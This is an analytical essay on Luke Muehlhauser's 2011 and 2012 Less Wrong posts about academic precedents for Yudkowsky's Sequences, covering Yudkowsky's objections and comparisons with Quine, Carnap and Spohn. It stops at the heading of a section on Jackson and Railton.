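# Luke Muehlhauser on the Academic Precedents of Less Wrong's Ideas

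## The academic sources Muehlhauser found for the Sequences

Less Wrong is an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its core texts are the Sequences, a long series of his essays on probability, human error, evolution, quantum physics, free will, ethics and AI. Luke Muehlhauser, a contributor to the forum, argued in posts there in March 2011 and September 2012 that academic philosophers and scientists had already stated many of the ideas in those essays, and that readers would benefit from knowing this. Yudkowsky objected that most of the resemblances were shallow.

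Yudkowsky wrote the essays between 2006 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and most first appeared on an older blog, Overcoming Bias. In a 2011 interview with MIRI, Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky wrote them because he wanted a community of people who could think clearly about hard problems such as Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. The essays have few citations, so a reader can finish dozens of them without learning which ideas come from textbooks and which are Yudkowsky's own.

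Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where he worked on AI risk, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In September 2011 it had only eight full-time staff, who together cost $368,000 a year, and Muehlhauser told MIRI that the Less Wrong community had been an "indispensable source of human and financial capital". The forum's reputation among outsiders therefore mattered to the institute. According to a February 2011 document from Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute's researchers Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were already looking for places to publish the group's ideas, hoping for more prestige and more contact with other intellectuals.

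Muehlhauser, a pastor's son from Minnesota, lost his faith in 2007 after reading scholarship on the historical Jesus, and later ran a blog called Common Sense Atheism. In the exchange with a Christian blogger that opens with *Letters to Luke (I)*, he introduced himself as the writer of "one of the most popular atheism blogs on the 'net". He also hosted a podcast on which he interviewed philosophers and scientists. In April 2011 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and became a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, which hired him as a researcher on 1 September and made him executive director by the end of the year. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) he said his rise to executive director had taken nine months. He held the post until 2015, when he announced his departure in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), and he now leads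 grantmaking on AI governance, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. He was a blogger with no position at the institute when he wrote the first of the two posts, and by the second he was head of the institute, which employed Yudkowsky.

### The call to read first

Muehlhauser urged Less Wrong to read the academic literature before he made any claim about precedents. In *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship* (early January 2011), he complained that Less Wrong too rarely practised scholarship, one of the twelve virtues Yudkowsky had listed. He drew his first examples from debates about God. Bart Ehrman, an agnostic, had argued, following Hume, that nobody can show that a past miracle took place. His Christian opponent, William Lane Craig, showed a slide of Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) and pointed out that Ehrman had considered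 only how improbable miracles are before the evidence is taken into account. Ehrman had no reply. Scholars had been discussing Hume's argument in those terms for two decades, and Muehlhauser could cite the pages containing the answer Ehrman needed.

In Muehlhauser's experience, most Less Wrong readers had never heard of formal epistemology, even though its subjects were central topics on the forum. This branch of philosophy puts induction, belief and choice into mathematical form and debates the foundations of probability and decision theory. He also cited a recent post in which Yudkowsky tackled procrastination by examining his own mind, without first looking up the research. Muehlhauser suggested a little background reading first, starting with the Wikipedia article, then the entry in a specialist encyclopedia, then a skim of a textbook. He said he had written almost nothing original in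 more than a thousand posts on his own blog, because he wanted to catch up with the experts before adding to their work.

The procrastination example Muehlhauser chose went badly for him, though it is only one case in one soft field. One commenter read the chapter he had linked to and found mostly casual surveys and vague categories, such as a division of procrastinators into "relaxed" and "tense-afraid". Muehlhauser first defended the chapter's controlled experiments, then conceded that it contained none. Another commenter didn't believe Yudkowsky's guess but still thought it more useful than the chapter.

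### The 2011 post: Less Wrong and Quine

In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, posted on 20 March 2011, Muehlhauser claimed that the forum's standard positions in philosophy had been standard in one movement within academic philosophy for half a century. He called the movement Quinean naturalism, after Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), who taught at Harvard for four decades.

Quine's naturalism starts from the idea that philosophers have no source of knowledge of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that science, rather than any philosophy prior to it, must find out what reality is like. He counted psychology, economics and history as sciences, and he regarded scientists as ordinary people who are more careful about evidence. Many philosophers would agree with this, but Quine also applied the view to itself.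 He held that the reasons for trusting scientific methods must also come from science, and he accepted that this is circular.

Muehlhauser found these positions in both Quine and Less Wrong:

- Philosophy is continuous with science, and where it isn't, it is bad philosophy.
- Empiricism and reductionism are right.
- Libertarian free will, the kind that requires choices to escape determination by earlier causes, does not exist.
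- Postmodernism is sophistry.
- The traditional big questions need dissolving, or else reframing until someone can solve them.
- Long disputes over the meaning of vague words such as "knowledge" are not worth having.
- There is no a priori knowledge (knowledge that owes nothing to experience) and no special philosophical insight.
- Philosophy should be about how the mind works; Quine wanted the theory of knowledge to become a chapter of psychology.

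Some of these items are stronger evidence than others. Many philosophers who are not Quineans reject postmodernism and libertarian free will, so agreement there shows little more than that Yudkowsky sides with most analytic philosophers. The dismissal of "knowledge" as a technical term is more distinctive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that Quine thought the word was fine for everyday use but too imprecise for anything else. "Reductionism" has more than one meaning. Quine did hold that only physical objects and sets exist. But he also argued that most sentences have no consequences for experience on their own, so he rejected another doctrine philosophers call reductionism, which says that each statement can be tested against experience separately.

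Readers also disputed the label. A commenter named djc, whom other users later took to be the philosopher David Chalmers, wrote that Less Wrong's philosophy was really "logical empiricism with a computational twist". Logical empiricism was the earlier movement of Rudolf Carnap, who deeply influenced Quine and whom Quine spent much of his career arguing against. Muehlhauser agreed "to some degree" but answered that logical empiricism was basically dead as a movement, while Quinean naturalism was still a major force. That is a fair reason for Less Wrong readers to seek out living Quinean philosophers, but a weaker reason to think the Sequences most resemble Quine's ideas. When someone else brought up William James and pragmatism, Muehlhauser agreed that particular pieces came from earlier traditions and said that Quine merely gave the "fullest" account.

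Muehlhauser was prompted by Yudkowsky's remark that he had never heard of any "centralized repository of reductionist-grade naturalistic cognitive philosophy". He replied that Quinean naturalism was exactly this. He named Hilary Kornblith, Stephen Stich, John Bickle, Patricia and Paul Churchland, Paul Thagard, Thomas Metzinger and Georg Northoff, and said that hundreds of philosophers did such work. If he was right, Yudkowsky was wrong to think the work scarce. But the reply doesn't show that the work was centralized. The authors he named were scattered over several subfields, and an outsider with limited time might well fail to find them.

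Muehlhauser acknowledged that these people were not typical. He wrote that most philosophy is still done in relative ignorance of cognitive science, and he illustrated this with a long quotation from the preface to *Rethinking Intuition*, a collection on the role of intuitive judgment in philosophy. The preface describes conceptual analysis, the search for a definition with no counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice means telling the truth and returning what one owes. Socrates answers that the definition fails because it would be unjust to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. He gives no argument that this would be unjust, and he and his listeners find it obvious. The preface criticizes philosophers for still relying on such judgments without any accepted account of why they deserve trust.

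Psychologists had meanwhile given two reasons for distrust. Eleanor Rosch and others found that people mostly do not sort things into categories by necessary and sufficient conditions, so the definitions philosophers look for may not exist. Studies of inference by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that people reasoned fallaciously and still accepted the fallacies after reflection. Muehlhauser grouped Less Wrong with the philosophers who wanted to rebuild philosophy around such findings, a movement he thought was at least two decades old.

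Muehlhauser said the naturalist camp was not the largest in philosophy. In *Setting Sail*, a study of how Quine's naturalism developed and how philosophers received it, Sander Verhaegh takes naturalism to dominate contemporary analytic philosophy, in large part because of Quine. They can both be right, because Muehlhauser was counting the people who use the science, while Verhaegh means the view that philosophy ought to be continuous with science, which a philosopher can hold without reading any psychology research. On Verhaegh's broader measure, Less Wrong's outlook looks even more ordinary than Muehlhauser claimed.

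### What he did not recommend

Muehlhauser added a note to the post saying that he did not recommend reading Quine. He thought most people should not spend their time even on Quinean philosophy, and that statistics, AI and cognitive science would serve them far better. He claimed only that mainstream philosophy makes some useful contributions, about twenty of which he listed elsewhere. He credited the forum with getting so much right despite having so little contact with the Quineans, and attributed this to the discipline of thinking like an AI researcher.

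Eight days later, Muehlhauser published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), in which he wrote that he probably agreed with Yudkowsky about the value of philosophy more than most of the forum's readers did. He thought that many naturalists understood the basics, but that their work contained more noise than work in behavioural economics, cognitive neuroscience, AI or statistics. He attributed this partly to training, since few naturalists had studied cognitive science or AI and most started from traditional frames and adjusted from there. He also blamed incentives, because naturalists spent much of their time defending elementary points against colleagues, and journals preferred established debates to questions such as how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. For someone with a hard problem to solve, he called mainstream philosophy "one of the last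 places you should look". He recommended asking a friend who knows the field what the standard positions are, then reading only the works that sound useful.

In the same post he told Less Wrong writers to always cite the relevant literature, to use a field's standard terms wherever possible, and to suspect that they hadn't looked hard enough if they found little to cite. He also wished that Yudkowsky's best work were not spread across hundreds of blog posts and written in Yudkowsky's own terminology. Although Muehlhauser advised reading little philosophy, he wanted it cited so that readers could check the claims and see the context. In the comments, djc gave some evidence that Yudkowsky's style was losing him an audience. He had sent Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a proposed rule for rational choice, to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and those who replied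 had not understood its main idea.

Muehlhauser treated citing academic work as a separate question from publishing in journals, and he soon changed his mind about publishing. In March 2011 he had urged the Singularity Institute to publish in mainstream journals to look more credible and attract other researchers. By December he was explaining why it mostly shouldn't: more people read the blog posts, revisions take dozens of hours, reviewers dislike ideas that sound weird, and publication takes four months to two years.

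### The 2012 post: a list of references

The second post, *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), is more practical and much broader. Muehlhauser thought that because Yudkowsky cited few sources and preferred to work philosophy out alone, readers were likely to think Less Wrong's views more parochial, and the Sequences more original, than they are. Readers who wanted to go deeper would also have trouble finding the related academic work. Muehlhauser doubted that Yudkowsky should have spent his own time on references, but had realised that he could supply some himself with little effort.

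Muehlhauser sorted the references by how likely a reader was to have missed the connection. He put the essays on evolution and cognitive biases among the obvious ones. The evolution essays mostly cover what any good textbook covers, and the bias essays follow Kahneman and his colleagues. He also put "belief in belief" there, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of thinking that one ought to believe something, as opposed to believing it.

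The less obvious connections are mostly philosophical. Yudkowsky's conclusion about free will is standard compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true, although he reaches it through material on causality that philosophers of free will seldom discuss. His theory of ethics resembles those of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton. He also wrote an essay on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already rewarded the people who will take only one of two boxes. The essay repeats an exchange that David Lewis wrote about in 1981, in which one side complains that the predictor rewards irrationality and the other asks why the first side isn't rich if it is so rational.

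Muehlhauser's last heading covers work he did not think Yudkowsky knew about when writing. A decision theory by Wolfgang Spohn resembles Yudkowsky's own, and *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* covers familiar topics in Bayesian epistemology, which uses probability to study belief. The heading also includes earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would quickly far surpass human intelligence, though Muehlhauser noted in that entry that Yudkowsky had cited some of them.

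The sources relate to the Sequences in different ways. Yudkowsky took "belief in belief" from Dennett, popularised the research on biases, and reached a conclusion about free will that many philosophers already held. If Muehlhauser is right, Yudkowsky and Spohn developed similar ideas independently. Some of the other sources are not precedents. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences by 2009, but Muehlhauser cited books and papers from 2009, 2010 and 2011 to support the point that human values are complex, and a 2011 book for the point that people are not purely selfish. These works are good further reading and draw on older research, but they were published too late to show that anyone made these points before Yudkowsky.

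One entry in Muehlhauser's 2012 list reflects a correction from Yudkowsky. In 2011, Muehlhauser had guessed in the comments that Yudkowsky's theory of truth came straight from the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Yudkowsky replied that it came from the logician Alfred Tarski, and that the idea he got from Peirce was that beliefs should "pay rent" by predicting experiences.

A commenter asked Muehlhauser whether he had searched for academic sources for any parts of the Sequences and found none. "I didn't look very hard," he replied. He had listed some of the precedents he already knew. An essay's absence from the list therefore doesn't suggest that it was original, and readers can't tell from the list what share of the Sequences has precedents. Muehlhauser praised the essays as engaging and often more transformative for readers than the academic versions. He also said they had much original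 content, then edited the sentence to add that probably most of their content was original. This is in tension with his opening complaint that readers miss the "close agreement" between the Sequences and academic work.

### Three claims that come apart

Muehlhauser argued that the ideas have precedents, that Less Wrong's views are less odd than they look, and that reading the literature is worthwhile. These three claims require different kinds of evidence.

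Comparing Yudkowsky's text with an earlier one is enough to show a precedent, whether or not he knew the earlier text or anyone else had read it. A list written from memory is enough to prove individual cases.

Hundreds of naturalist philosophers do a lot to make a view respectable, which one obscure paper cannot do. Compatibilism's standing as the most popular position on free will among philosophers also helps. A meetup organiser worried about how odd the group seemed, and wrote under the 2012 post that when he imagined telling newcomers where its ideas came from, half the time he pictured them deciding it was "some wacko internet cult". Another commenter, Thrasymachus, argued that Less Wrong seemed parochial because of its tone. Compatibilism had only a slender majority among the specialists, he said, yet Less Wrong treated the question as closed on the strength of a few blog posts that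 answered none of the standard objections. If he is right, citing professors who share the forum's views will not help much, because they hold those views less confidently.

Some of Muehlhauser's own evidence weakens the case for spending time on the academic precedents. Quinean naturalism was his best example in 2011, and he told people not to read it. If Yudkowsky reached the same conclusions alone, he evidently did not need the books for that, but he could have learned from them how those conclusions had been criticized. Muehlhauser mentions this benefit only in passing, in the entry on ethics, where he remarks that Yudkowsky's theory must face some of the same objections that philosophers had already raised against Jackson's and Railton's. This is probably the best reason he gives for looking up a precedent, since other people have had years to find out what is wrong with it.

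## Yudkowsky's reply and Muehlhauser's answers

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the 2011 post. He disputed few of the positions that Muehlhauser had matched with Quine's, but he thought they were too easy to matter. He had rejected libertarian free will the first time he considered it, at about fourteen, and he compared rejecting it to not believing in astrology. He called it "grade school arithmetic" and complained that philosophers were still arguing about it when they should have moved on to real questions.

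Muehlhauser protested that free will was only one of about a dozen points of agreement, and that he had most emphasized naturalized epistemology, Quine's proposal to study knowledge as part of psychology. A commenter, gjm, interpreted Yudkowsky as saying that Less Wrong starts from Quinean naturalism and goes on to do things that nobody in mainstream philosophy has thought of, while philosophers mostly do nothing interesting with the parts they have got right. Yudkowsky replied, "I affirm this interpretation," and later added that saying evolution is true is different from doing evolutionary biology.

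Another commenter thought the comparison with arithmetic was unfair to Quine. The commenter argued that Euclid deserves credit for his proofs even though schoolchildren can follow them, and that before Quine even clever people did not take Quinean naturalism for granted. That seems a good reply about credit, but it does less to show that Less Wrong's readers should spend time on Quine's successors, which was what Yudkowsky doubted.

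### Dissolving a question

Yudkowsky thought the valuable work was dissolving questions, which means explaining the mental process that makes a question seem puzzling in enough detail that no puzzle remains. With free will, for example, he asks why people feel that they have it, not whether they do. That question must have an answer, because something in the brain produces the feeling. The only other person he had seen dissolve questions was Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who wrote the philosophy book *Good and Real*, though he had heard rumours that Dennett also did it in books Yudkowsky hadn't read.

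His answer starts with how a mind makes plans. Suppose a woman reaches a junction where she can turn left to the beach or right to her office.

1. Her brain considers the actions she might take and works out where each would lead.
2. It labels the beach and the office as reachable. The Moon gets no label, because nothing she can do at the junction leads there. "Reachable" means only that she would get there if she chose the matching action, so the label can be correct for the beach even if she is certain to go to work.
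3. It compares the reachable outcomes, and she acts on the one she prefers.

She can't know which way she will go until the comparison is over, because the comparison settles it. Until then, both roads keep their labels. She isn't aware of her brain attaching the labels, so she notices only two roads, either of which she could take. On Yudkowsky's account, this is the feeling of freedom.

When she hears that the laws of physics allow only one outcome, the outcome seems to be out of her hands, because she pictures herself and physics as separate causes of the future. Yudkowsky replies that her deliberation is part of the physics. The laws lead her to the office through her comparing the two roads and preferring the office. A chess program is a simpler case. Its code and the position completely determine its move, but it still has to examine moves it will not play.

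Yudkowsky distinguished this from showing that a bias favours a belief. His friend Kip Werking had argued that many cognitive biases push people towards believing in libertarian free will. If Werking was right, people should trust the belief less, but they still wouldn't know what the mind is doing when two options seem open. An opponent could also look for biases that push the other way. Yudkowsky called such disputes "the war of surface intuitions", and he thought the reformers Muehlhauser had quoted were still at that stage. In his view, they had noticed that biases affect philosophers but had not shown how a specific algorithm produces a specific debate.

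Muehlhauser had read the free will essays and admired the approach, but he pointed out that, as far as he could recall, Yudkowsky's account cited none of the relevant science, while the philosophers he was recommending did. The account has some support without an experiment, because anything that plans has to do something like the three steps above. But the lack of evidence from psychology is a real weakness, because whether the human feeling of freedom comes from those steps is a question about human brains.

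Muehlhauser also asked why dissolving should be the only test. Most of Yudkowsky's own philosophical posts did other things, such as advising people how to reason despite their biases, which Quinean philosophers also wrote about. Yudkowsky answered that only work on the level of dissolving counted as useful philosophy, and that the rest was either not philosophy or more like background introductions. This answer protects his own posts by putting them in a different category, and the same move came up repeatedly once the two men began discussing examples.

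Yudkowsky's other reasons were practical. He expected philosophy to teach bad habits of thought that would leave people unable to do real work. He thought Quineans might share his assumptions, but their daily work had trained them as philosophers, and the Singularity Institute could not use them without extensive retraining. Muehlhauser, who had read a lot of naturalistic philosophy, replied that it had led him to almost all of Less Wrong's standard positions, making him at least one example of a reader who came to agree with Yudkowsky.

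### The list of useful contributions

Yudkowsky complained that Muehlhauser had made his case in the wrong order. He said that the way to persuade people that doctors are bad at probability is to first show them a problem that doctors get wrong. Similarly, he thought Muehlhauser should have opened with a big, concrete example of a philosopher dissolving a question that Less Wrong had not already covered. "Show me this field's power!" he wrote. Muehlhauser responded with a list of about twenty useful contributions from mainstream philosophy, and Yudkowsky went through more than half of them.

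Yudkowsky acknowledged a debt to Tarski, whose work on truth sets out the conditions under which the sentences of a formal language are true. But he credited Tarski as a mathematician, and said nobody needs to study philosophy to come across him. Muehlhauser answered that philosophers regard this work as one of their field's triumphs in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky had already credited Dennett for "belief in belief", and he called Dennett one of the known exceptions.

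The entry on Judea Pearl led to a correction. Pearl, an AI researcher, developed a mathematical treatment of causation that uses diagrams of what affects what. Muehlhauser granted that this was mostly a case of an outsider solving the philosophers' problems, but said that Pearl had used their research. Yudkowsky doubted that Pearl had. As he remembered, most philosophers at the time were claiming that causality was a mere illusion of correlation. He asked whether Pearl had named any earlier philosopher, other than a mathematician, who was getting causality right.

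A commenter called Jack replied that anyone who had read Pearl's book should know better. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had founded the approach that explains causation by what would have happened without the cause. Wesley Salmon's theory wasn't about correlation either, and James Woodward had done very similar work to Pearl's in a philosophy department. Jack recalled that Pearl cited all of them. Yudkowsky said Stalnaker's name sounded familiar from Pearl, took Jack's word for it and conceded the point.

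Jack also objected when Yudkowsky asked whether Tarski had done any philosophical work on truth apart from his mathematical logic. "Now you're just drawing lines around what you don't like", Jack wrote, accusing him of calling everything inside those lines philosophy. Jack proposed settling this with a sports draft, in which the philosophers pick Pearl and the mathematicians take Tarski before the philosophers can.

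The charge has some force. Yudkowsky had classed Tarski as a mathematician, Pearl and Drescher as AI researchers, and Dennett as an exception. He credited Nick Bostrom's work to the transhumanist movement, where Bostrom had started out, although Bostrom directed an institute at Oxford. If every good philosopher is reclassified this way, no list could have changed Yudkowsky's mind. But he was partly giving advice about where to look, and for that purpose the labels do matter, because a student of mathematical logic will come across Tarski anyway. Yudkowsky also granted that philosophers had done interesting work on Newcomb's problem and on the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate how long humanity will last from one's own place in the order of human births.

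Muehlhauser made a better case with Michael Bishop and J.D. Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2004), a book by two philosophers on how to use psychological findings to reason better. He said it read like a long sequence of Less Wrong posts, and it came out about two years before Yudkowsky began blogging on such topics. The book was also the main source for Muehlhauser's popular post on statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that often predict better than experts do. Yudkowsky replied that he knew about those rules from a chapter by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, and that this was not work done in philosophy. He was right about where the rules came from, but the origin of one finding doesn't count against Muehlhauser's claim that the two philosophers had written a useful book about applying such findings.

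Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed it. Muehlhauser noted that it plays a central role in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Yudkowsky's reply to the list stopped before this entry, but he returned to the idea later in the thread. He wrote that the philosophers' versions of it and of several related ideas were "never quite exactly right" because they started from other premises and nobody had designed them for Friendly AI. He said he had worked out his own positions as he needed them and then searched online for the nearest philosophical terms, some of which he had used in an interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez.

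Muehlhauser had called Michael Bratman's 1987 book on intention a major inspiration to AI researchers. Yudkowsky doubted this because he had checked an older edition of a standard AI textbook and found only one passing mention. Muehlhauser admitted that he did not know of the influence first-hand and had only seen several books refer to it. He also took predicate logic off his list after Yudkowsky objected that the useful understanding of logic came from mathematicians.

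The entries that came closest to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge appeared after the point where he broke off. Muehlhauser described Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* as a whole book about how evolution produced the cognitive algorithms behind the experience of free will. He also listed Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist who scans people's brains while they consider moral dilemmas, to find out which processes produce their judgments. Muehlhauser asked how Greene's work differed from dissolving a question. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether another philosopher on the list, Brian Talbot, had written about labelling possibilities as reachable. Talbot's paper was about intuitions in general, not free will. So Muehlhauser had not shown that any philosopher had anticipated Yudkowsky's particular account, and Yudkowsky had not dealt with the best candidates.

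Muehlhauser thought Less Wrong readers were applying a double standard, praising an idea in a blog post but calling it useless in a philosophy book. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that the forum already contained the easily found insights, so he expected to learn more from an extra hour of mathematics than from an extra hour of philosophy. He also no longer had much use for existing Less Wrong posts, because he had already learned what he expected to get from them. This explains why an experienced reader might stop looking for insights in either, but a newcomer to both has less reason to rule out philosophy.

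By the end, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed on most of the practical questions. Yudkowsky wrote that philosophers can be useful and that using their standard terms is sometimes desirable, but he denied that Less Wrong was a branch of mainstream philosophy. Muehlhauser said this resolved the disagreement to his satisfaction. He accepted that Yudkowsky had developed most of his ideas independently, but still thought their content placed him in the broadly Quinean movement. Both had a low opinion of most academic philosophy. Many of the forum's readers apparently liked it more, since Muehlhauser reported in *Philosophy* that they had "massively up-voted" his list.

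### The second argument

The dispute resumed when *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* appeared on 14 September 2012. This time Yudkowsky was defending the originality of his own essays, and he was angrier. He readily agreed that his material on evolution, cognitive biases and the standard parts of quantum physics was unoriginal. He said he hadn't claimed otherwise, since he had cited or quoted his sources, and that people introducing Less Wrong should send newcomers to those sources as much as possible. He objected instead to the philosophical entries.

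Yudkowsky argued that philosophers have held so many views that one can find a conclusion resembling almost any idea. Leibniz's theory that the world consists of simple, mind-like units resembles some modern ideas about quantum mechanics without time, but nobody could have derived the physics from it. Yudkowsky held that most of an idea's substance lies in its motives, the arguments that pin it down, the exact form of the conclusion and what people then do with it. For instance, saying that philosophical intuitions arise in the brain does not dissolve any particular question. He made a similar complaint about his decision theory. He also imagined a future writer, as generous to the Sequences as Muehlhauser had been to academia, who would wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky had invented everything in later epistemology and decision theory in 2008.

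This is Yudkowsky's best argument, and it is a good reason not to simply count matching conclusions. The matches still have some value, because the philosophers' objections to a conclusion can apply however Yudkowsky reached it. One can tell how much substance two theories share only by comparing them in detail, which neither man did in this exchange.

Muehlhauser answered that he had not made the claims Yudkowsky was attacking, and asked whether Yudkowsky had a browser script that stripped out all the qualifying words. *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* says that the evolution essays "mostly cover" textbook material and that the ethics essays include "dozens of lemmas" that philosophers had discussed before. Muehlhauser had not claimed that the motives and arguments were the same. The individual entries support him, but he did not qualify the phrase "close agreement" in his opening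 sentence.

Yudkowsky also complained that several of the cited works came out after the Sequences, and wrote that Muehlhauser might as well have claimed that academia was agreeing with him. Muehlhauser explained that he had chosen recent textbooks because they were up to date, and that they mostly summarized results at least a decade old. Daniel Batson's 2011 book on altruism summed up research that Batson had mostly published earlier. Only Talbot's 2009 work consisted almost entirely of newer material, and Muehlhauser had included it for completeness alongside an older paper on the same subject.

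Yudkowsky said he had yet to meet anyone who thought the Sequences were more original than they are, while Muehlhauser said this was the default reaction he encountered. A commenter named Thomas had just tried to name two ideas original to Yudkowsky and, by Muehlhauser's account, got both wrong. Muehlhauser said that people who knew the forum's account of ethics almost never knew its earlier counterparts unless they had studied the subject. He also described a conversation he had often had, in which someone began by calling Less Wrong's views parochial and weird, and he named mainstream work behind each one. After about five rounds, the person would seem embarrassed and ask him to email some reading from outside the forum. These are anecdotes, but Yudkowsky offered less to support his own impression, and people who overrate an author's originality may not be the most likely to bring it up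 with him.

Yudkowsky was most upset about the effect on readers. After reading the post, a long-time forum member tweeted that the Sequences were "mostly not original". Yudkowsky thought this was entirely predictable. He wrote that all readers strip out qualifying words, so a few qualifiers could not stop the main message from getting through. He also thought that people who believed the Sequences had already given them the academic literature would have no reason to read it. He would have preferred Muehlhauser to tell readers about books written in the same spirit with different content.

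This complaint led Muehlhauser to add his remark that most of the content was probably original. He conceded that he had probably underestimated how many people would misread him, because his own intentions were so clear to him. But he thought Yudkowsky, who had at first misread the post himself, was overestimating the number because of one tweet. Muehlhauser also had evidence that people followed up his references. Yudkowsky had recently praised a decision theory post by a contributor called Benja as original research, and Benja had said the idea clicked after he read a paper Muehlhauser had linked to. Another commenter called Muehlhauser's citations "absurdly useful".

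The person who wrote the tweet commented that they were surprised Yudkowsky disagreed with it. They had meant to attract people who imagined the Sequences as a million-word work of revelation, by telling them that a very large part was good popular science. They thought the Sequences contained a great deal of original material, but did not think most of the content was original. They held this opinion independently and had not simply missed Muehlhauser's qualifications. Yudkowsky's fear still had some basis, because another commenter, who had never read the Sequences, reported being much less likely to do so after Muehlhauser's post. The post had given that commenter the impression that a better organized literature already covered the same material.

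One commenter thought Muehlhauser's aims were good but that he had taken too little care to avoid the opposite error. The commenter said he had given no examples of where the Sequences were original and had not asked Yudkowsky to check his descriptions. Muehlhauser agreed that he could have spent a paragraph on their originality. He said Yudkowsky usually gave no feedback on drafts until Muehlhauser had stopped waiting and posted them. The two had now agreed that if Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky might plausibly disagree with something, he would give him a chance to comment before posting it. When other commenters began to discuss whether the post was a move against Yudkowsky, he replied that the thought of sabotage had never crossed his mind and that "Luke's not like that."

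## How close three of the precedents are

Yudkowsky counts a work as a real precedent only if it shares an argument with his essays as well as a conclusion. Quine's treatment of circularity meets that standard. Frank Jackson's theory of ethics mostly does not, although its conclusion is very close to Yudkowsky's. Wolfgang Spohn's decision theory meets it for Newcomb's problem, but perhaps not for a game between two copies of the same program.

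### Knowledge: Quine

If someone asks why the future should resemble the past, the answer "it always has" relies on the rule in doubt. Using psychology or biology to explain why human reasoning deserves trust has the same problem, because those sciences are products of human reasoning.

In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), Quine explained that philosophers had thought they must avoid this circle because they hoped to derive science from sensory experience, and such a derivation could not take its premises from science. He thought the derivation was impossible, since Hume had shown that even a modest generalization goes beyond anything people have observed. Carnap had then tried the smaller task of translating talk of physical objects into talk of experience, logic and set theory. Quine's view that most sentences have no consequences for experience on their own rules this out too. Once philosophers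 give up the derivation, they lose their reason for keeping science out of epistemology and can turn to psychology.

He applied this to induction in "Natural Kinds", an essay in the same book. He suggested that people's sense of which things are alike leads to good predictions partly because creatures with a poor sense of this tended to die before reproducing. He knew that the evidence for natural selection is itself inductive, and he accepted this circularity too.

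Yudkowsky's "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (2008) is about the same worry. He asks why he should trust Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and why he should trust his brain. He treats both as open to question. He can check how well the razor has worked and which problems his brain handles badly, but he has to use that same brain to check. He thinks we can tell by common sense that this kind of loop is different from a scrap of paper that reads "Trust me".

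Yudkowsky shares Quine's argument as well as his conclusion. Both say that nobody can inspect human reasoning from outside it, so the demand to do so is empty, and that the inspection should go ahead anyway with the best science available. Yudkowsky leaves out the failure of Carnap's translation, which mattered to Quine because he was arguing with people who had attempted it.

Yudkowsky also clarifies the limits of the argument by imagining creatures that expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. Asked why they keep using a rule that has always failed, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their rule is a reason to expect success. Their circular reasoning is as consistent as that of humans. Quine's remark about natural selection explains why such creatures would be rare, but it gives them no reason to change their minds, and Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would.

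One commenter on the 2011 post thought Quine's epistemology left out most of the point because it stops at how humans learn. Less Wrong, the commenter wrote, also works out how a perfectly rational AI would learn and uses that to improve human learning. Jaegwon Kim had made a more careful version of this complaint in "What Is 'Naturalized Epistemology'?" (1988). Kim argued that to call something evidence for a theory is to say it gives a person good reason to believe the theory. Psychology covers only which inputs cause which beliefs, and those causal links could differ between species. Kim concluded that if Quine drops the question of good reasons, he is no longer studying knowledge.

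Quine had answered this two years earlier, in a 1986 reply to the philosopher Morton White. He said he had not given up norms, and called normative epistemology a branch of engineering. Someone who wants true predictions can use science to learn which methods produce them, much as a bridge builder can use it to learn which designs hold. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he gave the example of the scientific finding that information about the world reaches people only through their senses, which is also a reason not to trust fortune-tellers.

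So the commenter's objection is fair to the 1969 essay, in which Quine says little about how people ought to reason, but not to his considered view. Kim's question is still worth asking both men. The engineering answer works among people who already agree on how to learn from a test, but Yudkowsky's backward minds could run the same tests and draw the opposite lesson.

The commenter was right about the ideal reasoner. Yudkowsky uses Bayes' theorem as a mathematical standard, so he can call an inference mistaken even when people still accept it on reflection. Quine never developed such a standard. Carnap tried to in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which treats the support that evidence gives a hypothesis as a matter of logic. Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap, later devised a theory of prediction that favors hypotheses a short computer program can express, and Less Wrong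 writers often treat it as the ideal. This supports djc's description of the forum's philosophy as logical empiricism with a computational twist.

On circularity, though, Carnap is further from Yudkowsky than Quine is. Carnap regarded the choice of a basic framework for science as a practical decision, not a claim that evidence could support, while Yudkowsky wants evidence even about Occam's razor. The two traditions also overlap here, since Quine took his favourite image for his position, a crew rebuilding their ship at sea, from the logical empiricist Otto Neurath. Muehlhauser's precedent is the right one for the argument about justification, although djc found a better one for the probability theory.

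### Ethics: Jackson and Railton

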